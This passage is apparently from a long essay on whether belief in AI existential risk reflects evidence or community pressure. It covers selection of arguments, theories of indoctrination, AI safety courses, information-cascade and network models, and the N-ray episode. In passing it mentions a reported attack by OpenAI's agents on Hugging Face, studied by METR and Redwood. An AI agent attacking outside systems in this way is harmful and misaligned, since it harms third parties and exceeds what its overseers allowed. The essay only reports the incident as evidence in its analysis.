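A person who escaped both kinds of pressure could still get a distorted view of the evidence. The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out in 2023 that selection affects arguments as well as people. People who find the case for AI existential risk convincing may spend years, some of them professionally, looking for further arguments and improving the ones they have, while those who are unconvinced usually work on something else. The arguments that reach a newcomer will therefore be skewed towards the case for risk, even if everyone involved is honest.

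Suppose twenty people look for reasons to expect a catastrophe and two look for reasons not to. Each finds one fairly good argument a year, as clever people can on most difficult questions. After five years there are a hundred arguments on one side and ten on the other. A newcomer who reads them all and judges each one fairly may be impressed by the imbalance, but the imbalance would be the same if the danger were imaginary. She needs to ask how many arguments of this quality she would expect to find if there were no danger, given how many people were looking.

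This matters for Cohen's reply to the depth solution, which assumed that the other side has an equally deep case. That was reasonable for Oxford and Harvard, which both employed philosophers to think about meaning, but it may be wrong about AI risk. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to form institutes to study it, so they may not have developed their best arguments yet.

The imbalance does not weaken any particular argument. If someone shows that a proposed method of controlling AI would fail, it doesn't matter that she was hoping to find a flaw. Sempere's point applies mainly to conclusions that rest on the number of arguments, or on a general impression that the worried side can answer every objection. Some selection favors reassuring arguments too, because companies that sell AI have the money and motive to look for them.

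One remedy is to pay capable but unpersuaded people to work on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this on a small scale when it had sceptics spend weeks studying the case for worrying. They remained unpersuaded but did not think the subject was silly. Many regarded even their own low estimates as worryingly high, given what was at stake.

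## Education, indoctrination and how AI risk is taught

Many people first meet the case for AI existential risk in a free course, student reading group or fellowship run by members of the AI risk community. That need not count against what they learn. Most of us believe in germs because a teacher told us about them, and that is a good reason to believe in them. But when a child in a strict sect gets her beliefs from teachers, we tend to think that is a reason to doubt those beliefs. The second kind of teaching is usually called indoctrination, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes it from other teaching.

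### What makes teaching indoctrination

Some accounts define indoctrination by the teacher's aim. On this view, a party instructor indoctrinates recruits if he wants them to keep the party's doctrine whatever they later learn. But a teacher who sincerely wants her pupils to think for themselves may still look so hurt when they question her faith that they stop asking, and they could end up as rigid as the recruits.

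An account based on method handles her better, since she discourages questions. But nobody could raise children without some of the same methods. A parent frightens a toddler away from a hot stove without asking the child to consider the evidence. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, answer that the toddler can't yet follow the reasons, so the parent isn't bypassing the child's reasoning. They object to methods that unnecessarily bypass or stunt a person's reasoning, as when adults tell a child that giving up belief in God leads to damnation.

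Another proposal is that teachers can indoctrinate people only in certain kinds of content, such as religious or political doctrines. This explains why nobody complains of being indoctrinated in long division. But a course that compares five religions fairly has religious content and indoctrinates nobody, and a government could indoctrinate schoolchildren by drilling them in a false harvest figure, which is hardly a doctrine.

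Finally, one can look at the result, a pupil who is closed to counter-evidence. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom DiPaolo and Simpson quote, describes a child in a racist society who meets an obviously brilliant black person. An adult tells the child that the person "must have some white blood". The child learns both a belief and a way to explain away evidence against it. But being closed to counter-evidence is not always a sign of bad teaching. Most people would refuse to spend an afternoon reading a flat-earth pamphlet, and that doesn't mean their geography teachers taught them badly.

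DiPaolo and Simpson define indoctrination by both method and result, as practices that tend to produce absolute and inflexible acceptance of a doctrine. They suggest five such practices: discouraging critical questions, presenting belief as loyalty to a group, teaching pupils to trust believers and distrust dissenters, attaching pride to belief and shame to doubt, and repeating the doctrine far more than learning it requires. Indoctrination comes in degrees. A child in an isolated and doctrinally strict community is a clear case, and a graduate student among like-minded scholars with unusual views, which is roughly Cohen's position, is a mixed one.

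### Why "you only believe that because" might matter

DiPaolo and Simpson's main example is Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. His aunt once gave him a feminist book, and he liked it until his seminary teachers scolded him for his sympathies. She now tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because he was raised to find patriarchy natural.

Roger White and Mogensen would say that her remark matters only if it reminds Ernest that able people disagree with him. Elga and Schoenfield would have him ask whether he has lived up to his own standards of reasoning. DiPaolo and Simpson think both suggestions make the remark nearly useless, because Ernest already knows that people disagree and already thinks he reasons well. If he reconsiders his opponents, he will probably rate them as low as before, particularly if his teachers taught him to. But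 he may never have considered what happened at the seminary as a reason for doubt.

He would have to investigate. In a shorter essay, *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson recommend asking relatives, friends and former teachers what they remember, and spending time in unfamiliar communities. Buchanan left his racist community at eighteen, and only then came to see that its worldview rested on false beliefs.

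Suppose Ernest finds that his teachers did indoctrinate him. DiPaolo and Simpson say he should be less confident in what they taught him, because indoctrination is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces more false beliefs than true ones. They think everyone has to accept this. A Catholic may think that children indoctrinated into Catholicism learn the truth, but she must also think that children indoctrinated into Islam or atheism learn falsehoods, and there are more of those children. DiPaolo and Simpson compare indoctrination to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A reader who is 90 per cent confident of a headline and then learns that it came from *The Onion* should think it is probably false.

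Comparing indoctrination to satire is not quite right. Suppose there are ten sects with ten incompatible creeds, one of which is true. Nine in ten of their pupils believe something false, so the method is anti-reliable. But each sect would teach its creed whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and an outsider who gave each creed a 10 per cent chance should not change that estimate. A satirical newspaper prints a headline partly because it is false, which pushes the ratio below 1. Indoctrination would resemble satire only if false creeds needed it more than true ones. That is plausible, because a teacher with good evidence has less reason to frighten anyone, but it is a further claim. DiPaolo and Simpson rightly say that their argument would change little if indoctrination were merely unreliable, since Ernest should still go back to whatever confidence his other evidence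 supports.

None of this leads to general scepticism, because most people have no reason to suspect that indoctrination gave them their everyday beliefs, such as where they left their keys. DiPaolo and Simpson agree with Vavova that a person should worry when she has a good independent reason to think she is mistaken, but they find Vavova's account too generic. Still, a history of indoctrination seems to be an excellent example of the kind of reason Vavova means. DiPaolo and Simpson mostly add a description of what to look for in one's own education, which is more useful to the researcher in Berkeley than another reminder that people disagree with her.

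### Relying on other people

The philosopher Neil Levy is much more relaxed about communities that shape their members' beliefs. In his book *Bad Beliefs*, he argued that good thinking is spread across many people and over time, and that even false beliefs usually arise through rational processes. In *Response to Commentators*, he defends the example of an ordinary conservative who dismisses climate change. Her friends agree with one another, and so do the politicians and news sources she trusts, and she has good reason to think those politicians and sources are in touch with real experts. She would become less confident if she saw people giving up the view or trustworthy experts dissenting. Levy concludes that her deference is rational.

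Some of the five practices look less sinister on this view. Hearing a claim repeatedly makes people more inclined to believe it, and Levy thinks this is mostly sensible, since a claim with many sources is more likely to be true. He also thinks people rarely pass on a claim without checking whether it is plausible, so each person who repeats it adds some evidence for it. In terms of the earlier model of what an outsider can learn from a member's belief, Levy expects s, the share of people who would hold the local view whether or not it was true, to be small.

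Critics pointed out that an ordinary person in a white supremacist society might then be rational to accept its ideology. Levy accepts this and adds that Mary Wollstonecraft, who rejected the elite view that women were less intelligent, was not irrational either, because she was in a rare position where orthodox opinion carried less weight.

We can use this to decide whom to blame, but Cohen wanted to know whether his belief was true. Levy's safeguard also depends on the conservative's ability to recognise a trustworthy dissenter. If her community has taught her that anyone who dissents is corrupt or stupid, she can defer rationally and never receive the warning. So deference is safest in a community whose members still consider some of their critics competent.

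A student who knows that teachers shape conclusions can't solve the problem by resisting her teachers, because she would keep the opinions she arrived with, which also came from outside influences. Even if every student resisted exactly enough to remove the correlation between schools and opinions, they would be no more likely to be right. She can look for teachers and friends who think differently, though the ones she likes best will probably still influence her most. It is more useful to ask whether she hears the best objections from people who believe them, whether she would lose a job or friends by disagreeing, and whether people who finish the course change their minds, and in which direction.

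### Who teaches the objections

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit founded in 2022 and based in London with an office in San Francisco, runs some of the best-known introductory courses. Its *AGI Strategy* course is free and takes 25 hours. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The course has five sessions, in which about eight students meet online with an AI safety expert after three hours of reading and writing. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people. It addresses the course to people who have read some essays and already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan, so many of its students have partly made up their minds before they enrol.

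In September 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* had five units, on the race to build AGI, what drives progress, how AI could cause harm, what might be done, and how to start contributing. The fourth ended with sessions called "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation". These sessions are hard to reconcile with the first of DiPaolo and Simpson's practices, discouraging critical questions, though the objections come late, after a unit on loss of control and other harms. The first unit also had a session on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Students can check published reports of such an incident, so they don't have to rely on their teachers' word.

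Mill thought a student should hear objections from people who actually believe them, because his own teachers will present them weakly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a good test of whether courses on AI risk do this, as it is probably the most prominent recent statement of the sceptical view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and organisations will stay in control of advanced AI, and that the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. In April 2026, the session on an intelligence explosion in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* had three main readings, including "The Most Important Time in History Is Now". Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came up only in optional commentaries, but so did *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

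For comparison, the political scientist Henry Farrell's draft syllabus, *The political economy of AI*, assigns master's students *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* in the first week, along with an essay he co-wrote that treats large models as a cultural and social technology. The students therefore encounter the disagreement before adopting either side's vocabulary.

Student groups vary in how they cover objections. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the group MIT AI Alignment, lists sessions on threat models, deception and interpretability, and a final one on research and careers. No session is listed as being about objections, although students can raise them in any session. A student's notes from another reading group, *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025), show that the final week included *AI as Normal Technology*. The notes summarise it fairly but call it "contrarian", and the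 same week covered how individuals can help to solve the problem.

BlueDot's students encounter a lot of disagreement about what to do. BlueDot Impact's staff consulted more than 50 AI safety experts for its *Course portfolio vision*, and the experts' suggestions ranged from government control of AI training to complete decentralisation. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists contested questions in the governance course, including whether anyone should ever slow frontier development. One of its exercises, "Argue it out (with yourself)", is good practice, but Mill recommended hearing opposing arguments from people who believe them. Most of these disputes are between people who already think the danger is serious, so students can follow them without hearing anyone question whether it is.

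Sceptics are partly responsible for the gap because, as Sempere pointed out, they usually work on something else. *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (Vinding, 2017) collects arguments against the idea that AI will suddenly improve itself to vastly superhuman levels. Vinding knew of no book devoted to these arguments when he compiled it. A course organiser who wants the best objections may have similar trouble finding them.

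Fellowships are more openly partisan. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, written for a strategy fellowship, calls its selection opinionated and says it reflects ideas that its author and his colleagues regularly use. It also suggests considering whether the readings are right and how their predictions have turned out. This is a good exercise because a failed prediction is evidence that doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion.

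The LessWrong Sequences, a long series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009, have no classes or facilitator. Many prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The Sequences are mainly about how to reason, and they urge readers to change their minds when the evidence changes. But a reader who learns her standards of good reasoning from Yudkowsky, and then uses them to judge his case about AI, is in something like Cohen's position when he read Quine after a year at Oxford. She can at least read Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky at length in a 2008 debate about how suddenly AI might take off.

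### Jobs and friendships

BlueDot describes its introductory course as a launchpad for a career in AI safety and promises that students will meet people who can "open doors". BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* gives the organisation's mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". Lens Academy's *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* offers to teach strategic reasoning that "impresses hiring managers". If indoctrination is defined by the teacher's aim, this does not yet qualify. A medical school also recruits and trains a workforce, and it uncontroversially takes the existence of disease for granted. But many competent people doubt whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and a student who hopes for a job in AI safety has a motive not to share that doubt.

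The motive is weaker for most students than the advertising suggests. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports that, out of more than 10,000 former students, hundreds now work in the field. So over nine in ten probably work elsewhere and can change their minds without losing much.

It is stronger for people who stay. Transformer reports that Bay Area safety researchers commonly have close friends, colleagues and partners in the same organisations, and that a small group of funders pays for much of the training. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so it has funded some criticism of the community it supports. On the Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to LessWrong, new members need the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment professionally.

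Scientists in other fields marry each other too, and a physicist who stopped believing in atoms would also have trouble finding work. Social pressure has also discouraged concern about AI risk. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. A young researcher at a university or at OpenAI might have kept quiet about being worried.

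*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how the AI safety community teaches and recruits. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models. She notices only later that the community that influenced her decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments. Ahmed and colleagues examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

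Some reinforcement of this kind is normal. Molecular biologists also train the people who will later review their papers. It becomes a problem if people who are unconvinced drop out of the process, and showing that would require following the students who left for that reason. Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the culture is crucial for evaluating its claims, which is compatible with the claims being true. In a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, Ahmed goes further and argues that the community keeps reproducing the urgency that props it up. That may be so, but people who had noticed a real emergency would also keep reproducing urgency.

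When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, the few comments were about how hard the introduction was to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a more substantial response. It accepts that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture, and it proposes formal rules, such as mandatory sharing of research materials, so that outsiders can challenge insiders' claims. These rules would help with experiments but would do less for the general argument that advanced AI is likely to escape control, because anyone can already read that argument and people still assess it very differently.

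Insiders show some signs of tolerating doubt. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers what big mistakes their community had made, and told them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. A LessWrong post, *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, mocks the "pyramid scheme" reasoning that anyone who recruits two people has doubled her impact. The writer points out that if everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would do the actual work.

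### Whether graduates change their minds

Lists of employers show where former students went, but not what they believed before they enrolled. A few graduates have described the effect on themselves. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) says he had previously written that people should hand more decisions to AI, because statistical predictions often beat human judgment. He recommends BlueDot's course, whose discussions got him absorbed in the risk that people will slowly lose control of their institutions as AI takes over more decisions. He still thinks his earlier point was right and finds the tension interesting. Someone who had learned to explain away inconvenient evidence would not behave this way. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a graduate who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praises the course for moving from understanding the problem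 to what one can do about it.

Both liked the course, and people who found it unconvincing are less likely to write about it. Even a complete record would be hard to interpret if it showed only that most students became more worried, because a good course on a real danger and effective propaganda would both have that effect.

Students who arrive with extreme opinions would be more informative. Suppose a course organiser asked everyone, including those who later dropped out, to estimate the risk at the start and again six months after the course ended. A student who arrives 95 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone has probably overlooked some good objections. A course that taught those objections well should lower some of these students' estimates, even if it raised the estimates of students who had never thought about the subject. If nearly everyone's estimate rose, wherever it started,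 it would seem more likely that students were learning what the group believes.

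## When closely connected communities converge on error

A community can agree on something false even if nobody indoctrinated its members and all of them reason well. So someone who trusts her colleagues needs to know more than that they are clever and honest. Economists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to work out when rational people would agree on the same false belief, and experimenters have tested some of the models on real groups.

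### Information cascades

An informational cascade begins when seeing what others did gives someone good reason to do the same, whatever her own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people deciding one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new kind of seed. The seed is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose each person has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. She can see everyone's earlier decisions, but not their hints. Anyone who finds the two options equally attractive tosses a coin.

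1. The first person has only her own hint, so she follows it, and everyone behind her can tell what it was.
2. Suppose she adopts the seed. If the second person's hint is also favourable, he adopts it too. If his hint is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both adopt it, the third person should do so even if her own hint is unfavourable. Two adoptions have a probability of 0.595 if the seed is good and 0.195 if it is bad, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3.05. Her hint has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Together they come to 1.31, so she should still be 57 per cent confident that the seed is good.

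The fourth person realises that the third would have adopted the seed whatever her hint, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was, so he adopts the seed too, as does everyone after him. If the first two people reject the seed, everyone after them also rejects it. If the first two decide differently, their hints cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

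If the seed is good, the first two people both adopt it 59.5 per cent of the time and both reject it 19.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise the process starts again with the next pair. The share of wrong cascades is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 per cent. For hints that are right with probability p, the share is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

| How often each hint is right | How often one person alone is wrong | How often a cascade is wrong |
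|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Even an endless queue does only a little better than one person relying on her own hint, although its members together have plenty of information. If 101 people with hints that are right 70 per cent of the time voted before seeing one another's decisions, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. Nobody in the queue reasons badly, however. If the cascade began with the first two people, the thousandth should be only 75 per cent confident in the queue's choice before considering her own hint, because the 997 decisions in between add no information.

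Someone slightly better informed can make matters worse by going first. Suppose the first person's hints are right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's are right 70 per cent of the time. The second person should copy her regardless of his own hint, and so should everyone after him, so the whole group is wrong whenever she is, which is 29 per cent of the time. Later members would do better if the first person were slightly less reliable than they are, because the second person would then follow his own hint and reveal it to them.

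Cascades are also fragile, since they rest on so little evidence. If hints are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86 per cent if on average one extra hint becomes public, and to 98 per cent if ten do. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, but fell to 3 per cent two years later after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. By contrast, when people agree because they fear punishment or like to conform, their agreement gets harder to break as more people join.

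In laboratory experiments on cascades, people typically draw coloured marbles from a bag in private and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that groups waste information much as the theory predicts, though individuals don't reason exactly as it assumes. Some trust their own draw when they should follow the others, which helps the people after them. But people also fail to see that they should ignore announcements late in a cascade, so they can mistake copied answers for independent evidence.

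### Sharing evidence too quickly

Sharing results as well as conclusions, as researchers usually do, ought to prevent cascades of this kind, but it can also lead a group astray. Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. The last two therefore try the new treatment, while the first two use the old one, which produces no evidence about the new.

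The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly badly. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After hearing both results, even the most optimistic researcher is only 46 per cent confident that it is better, so all four go back to the old treatment and never discover their mistake. If she had known only her own result, she would still have been 56 per cent confident and would have run another trial.

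Zollman studied this problem with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time, but for all anyone knows the figure could be 49.9. In each round, people who think B is probably better try it 1,000 times, and the rest use A. Everyone then sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, and updates by Bayes' rule:

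new odds that B is better = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(successes of B − failures of B).

On average, 1,000 trials of B produce only two more successes than failures, but chance typically moves that difference by about 32 in either direction. About 46 per cent of batches therefore contain more failures than successes. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident in B and sees 490 successes and 510 failures. Her confidence drops to 49 per cent, and she stops testing B. A result at least that bad occurs about a quarter of the time.

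Zollman compared several networks, running each simulation 10,000 times. In the cycle, people sit in a ring and see only the results of the person on either side. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The complete network settled much faster, but the cycle settled more often on the better option, B. When everyone in the complete network sees a run of unlucky results at once, it may persuade them all to drop B. In the cycle only a few people see those results, and others carry on testing B. Rosenstock and other philosophers call the cycle's advantage the Zollman effect.

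In the model, a group can stay wrong only by giving up on B when B is better, because nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If B is worse, the people who try it keep getting evidence against it, and the group always ends up with A.

### When more communication does no harm

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran the model with many other settings and found that the Zollman effect usually disappeared. With ten people and 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51 per cent of the time. It had disappeared by 52.5 per cent, where only about one batch in twenty is misleading.

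The effect was stronger when people ran fewer trials per round, and weaker in larger groups. With 100 people and B back at 50.1 per cent, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and the cycle always did. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle took 1,977, which is a lot of extra time to spend avoiding an error that occurs less than 1 per cent of the time.

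The effect therefore occurs only when the problem is hard, with similar options, little data and few researchers. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to tell people to share less evidence just when evidence is scarce. A group could instead demand more data before it settles a question, or include people who keep testing an option that looks unpromising. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members are biased and try to sway everyone else, and well-connected groups do better.

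Even hard problems don't always produce the effect. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, made Zollman's scientists more realistic. In one version, scientists changed theories only after the rival had looked better for ten rounds. In another, they treated two theories as equally good unless their estimated success rates differed by more than 0.1. Either change removed the cycle's advantage, and sometimes the cycle did worse. The advantage came back when Frey and Šešelja looked only at runs resembling the history of research on stomach ulcers, Zollman's example of a good theory that scientists abandoned too early. Even in those runs, making scientists slower to switch could help more than reducing their contact.

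Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, concludes that a highly simplified model of this sort at first shows only that something is possible, not when it would happen. This is true of Zollman's result, which refutes the assumption that sharing more evidence always helps. We can't conclude from it that a real community is wrong just because its members talk to one another a lot.

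### Distrust between groups

In Zollman's model, researchers take one another's results at face value. O'Connor and Weatherall changed this assumption in *Scientific Polarization* (2017), so that researchers trust one another's evidence less the further apart their beliefs are. The community can then split into two camps that ignore each other, and one camp stays wrong permanently even though the other has the evidence that would correct it.

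Suppose a safety researcher reports a worrying experiment, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 4 for anyone who trusts her. A colleague who was 50 per cent confident that AI is dangerous rises to 80 per cent. A sceptic who was 5 per cent confident would rise to 17 per cent if he trusted her too. But he thinks that three in four people in her position would report something worrying whatever they found. By the formula for a community member's belief, the ratio for him is then only 1.19, and he rises to 6 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 74, although both updated correctly on the same news.

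Whether a sceptic is reasonable to distrust a researcher who believes AI is dangerous depends on his reasons. If she has exaggerated results before, he has a reason independent of their dispute. If he distrusts her only because she believes AI is dangerous, he is relying on his own view of the question in dispute.

Groups can also keep disagreeing without distrusting each other. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute from eighteenth-century chemistry. On one theory, burning things release a substance called phlogiston and so lose weight; on the other, they combine with oxygen and gain weight. Eight simulated chemists saw only how much gas a burning material absorbed, for which both theories made the same prediction, and eight saw only how its weight changed. When the chemists told one another what they expected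 to observe on each theory, but not which theory they favoured, the first group came to prefer phlogiston and the second oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

Although cascades arise from sharing conclusions, sharing them helped here because the chemists who weighed substances had decisive evidence, and their support for oxygen grew as the evidence did. In a cascade, the hundredth person's decision rests on less evidence than the second's, but observers who don't know the order can't tell. Conclusions are therefore more useful when people can also see how much evidence each one rests on.

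### Too much weight on a few people

On many questions, no new evidence arrives for long periods, and people mostly hear one another's opinions. *Networks* (2016), a review of network economics, traces a standard model of this situation to DeGroot. In the model, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her neighbours' opinions and perhaps her own. Everyone in a connected group usually ends up with the same opinion, which is an average of their initial opinions weighted by each person's influence.

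In a hypothetical community of a founder and 100 other members, every member moves a fifth of the way towards the founder's estimate in each round, and the founder moves a fifth of the way towards the members' average. The founder ends up with half of the influence on the final estimate. If she starts by putting AI existential risk at 50 per cent and the members start at an average of 10 per cent, everyone's estimate approaches 30 per cent. If all 101 people had equal influence, they would settle at just over 10 per cent.

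If everyone's starting errors are independent and about the same size, the opinion of these 101 people is about as accurate as the average opinion of four independent people. Adding members barely helps, because the founder still has half the influence. In 2010, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that a large group of this kind reliably gets close to the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

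Unequal influence is not always bad. Zollman notes in his review that when some people are more reliable than others, the best networks give them more connections. But the founder would deserve half of the influence only if her errors were typically a tenth the size of other members'. Members would also need a way to recognise her reliability that didn't depend on her having already persuaded them.

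### Experiments with groups of people

Experiments support parts of these models. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students factual questions with numerical answers, then let some of them see other people's answers and revise their own. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites this work for the finding that when people observe one another, their opinions become more alike, the group's error increases and people become overconfident. The overconfidence is easy to understand, because a group whose five guesses narrow from between 10 and 50 to between 28 and 32 looks much better informed, even though it has learned nothing about the world.

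Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) placed people in networks, asked them for estimates and let them revise their estimates after seeing their neighbours' answers. According to Zollman, in both this experiment and an earlier one by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, the group's answer shifted towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections, as the averaging model predicts. But Becker and his colleagues also found that when everyone had the same number of connections, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate. So social influence does not always cause the harm that Lorenz's group found. One likely reason for the improvement is that people with better first guesses tend to revise them less, which gives them more influence than a simple average would.

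The evidence on dense networks is more mixed. Zollman reports that in one experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, people in a network with fewer links made more accurate estimates than people who could all see one another's answers, which the averaging model does not predict. Rosenstock and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone that gave groups search problems, in which each person tries out solutions and sees how well her neighbours' solutions score. Less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder problems, perhaps because a group that copies its best early solution may never try a better one.

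It may also matter when people talk. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites an experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which groups that communicated only at intervals could beat groups in constant contact, because the breaks gave people time to explore independently. Research groups could try this and still share all their results with one another. These experiments are short, though, and usually have a known right answer. Participants don't depend on one another for jobs or friendship, and they soon learn whether they were right.

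### How well the models fit the AI risk community

None of these researchers studied the AI risk community, and some of their models fit it much better than others. A simple cascade is unlikely among people who have read the main arguments, because members publish their reasoning at length. Probabilities given without reasoning are more of a problem, because a newcomer who hears several respected people say 10 per cent can't tell who worked it out and who adopted a figure that sounded reasonable. The nearly identical figures from Hinton and Hubinger are an example.

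Cascades should also break easily, but weeks of debate with well-informed sceptics only slightly changed the views of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. This suggests that something firmer than a cascade supports their view. It might be good arguments, but it might also be friendships and jobs, which can sustain a view long after the original reasons for it have become doubtful. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds conformity pressure to Zollman's set-up and finds that it does more harm than good, even though the scientists still share their data.

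The community meets two of the conditions for the Zollman effect, since many members are in close contact and the problem is very hard. Nobody can run repeated trials of advanced AI to measure how often it causes a catastrophe. Experiments on today's systems provide some evidence, but people disagree about how much we can learn from them about more capable systems. But the community is no longer very small, and many members have held their views for years. In Frey and Šešelja's simulations, that kind of persistence was enough to remove the effect.

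Zollman's model also better explains how a profession could overlook a real danger than how a community could go on believing in an imaginary one, which is the mistake critics of the community have in mind. In the model, the lasting error is to abandon a question too early. People who think AI is dangerous keep studying the danger, much as the optimistic doctors keep testing the new treatment. Unconvinced people, as Sempere noted, usually work on something else.

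The second kind of error is still possible if further research can't distinguish a true belief from a false one. Suppose safety researchers would find about as many worrying results whether or not AI will stay under control. Then decades of honest work would not correct a false belief, however well the researchers shared their findings. Worried researchers can reduce this problem by saying in advance which results would reassure them.

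The averaging model is more troubling for the community, because many members learned the case for AI risk from the same few writers, particularly Yudkowsky and Bostrom. If those writers' early estimates still influence everyone's opinion, agreement among hundreds of people may reflect only a few independent judgments. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving can have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind, by helping to decide who can afford to stay in the field.

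If the community's members simply averaged their opinions, they should have settled on a single number by now, yet Irving and Nanda, for example, still give different estimates. Such differences don't show how far the whole range has shifted, though. If everyone in a group moves halfway towards a founder who says 50 per cent, people who would have said 2 and 20 per cent will say 26 and 35, and will still disagree.

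Distrust may do the most damage between the community and its critics. Someone who regards METR and Redwood as part of a worried network may discount whatever they found about the attack on Hugging Face. Members of that network may likewise discount reassuring results from companies that sell AI. If outsiders could check the logs and test procedures, sceptics could examine the evidence without first deciding whom to trust.

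Dissenters inside the community could help too. In Zollman's model, one person who keeps testing an option everyone else has dropped can bring the whole group back to it, but only if her neighbours believe her results.

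## Local schools of thought in science and whether they proved right

Network models can show how a community might come to agree on something false, but not how often real communities do. If most scientific views that flourished in only one place had turned out to be wrong, anyone who holds such a view today would have an independent reason to doubt it. But scientists have dropped some local views within a few years and adopted others everywhere after decades of neglect. Some scientists who held local views had evidence that outsiders hadn't seen, while others relied only on their colleagues' agreement.

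### N-rays in Nancy

In spring 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. Physicists had recently found X-rays and several kinds of radioactivity, so another discovery was no great surprise. Nobody could see the rays directly, so observers sat in a dark room and watched for a faint spark or a patch of luminous paint to brighten slightly.

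In *The One-Dimensionality of Scientific Relativism*, Laki counts about 300 papers on N-rays by 120 researchers, and at least 40 people who claimed to have demonstrated the rays between 1903 and 1906. Most supporters worked in Nancy or Paris. Physiologists reported that the human nervous system gave off N-rays, and that the rays grew stronger with mental or physical effort. The rays also seemed to explain why patients with hysteria had unusually sensitive sight.

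Physicists in Germany, Britain and the United States mostly saw nothing. Some objected that the rays' properties conflicted with accepted theory, but Blondlot could answer that radiation was a new subject and the theory might be wrong. In November 1903 the German physicist Otto Lummer suggested that the brightening came from the observers' eyes, because the two kinds of light-sensitive cell in the retina respond differently to faint light. Blondlot sometimes replied that his critics' eyes were not sensitive enough. According to The Spectator (1907), some Frenchmen suggested that only the more sensitive brains of "the Latin races" could detect the rays.

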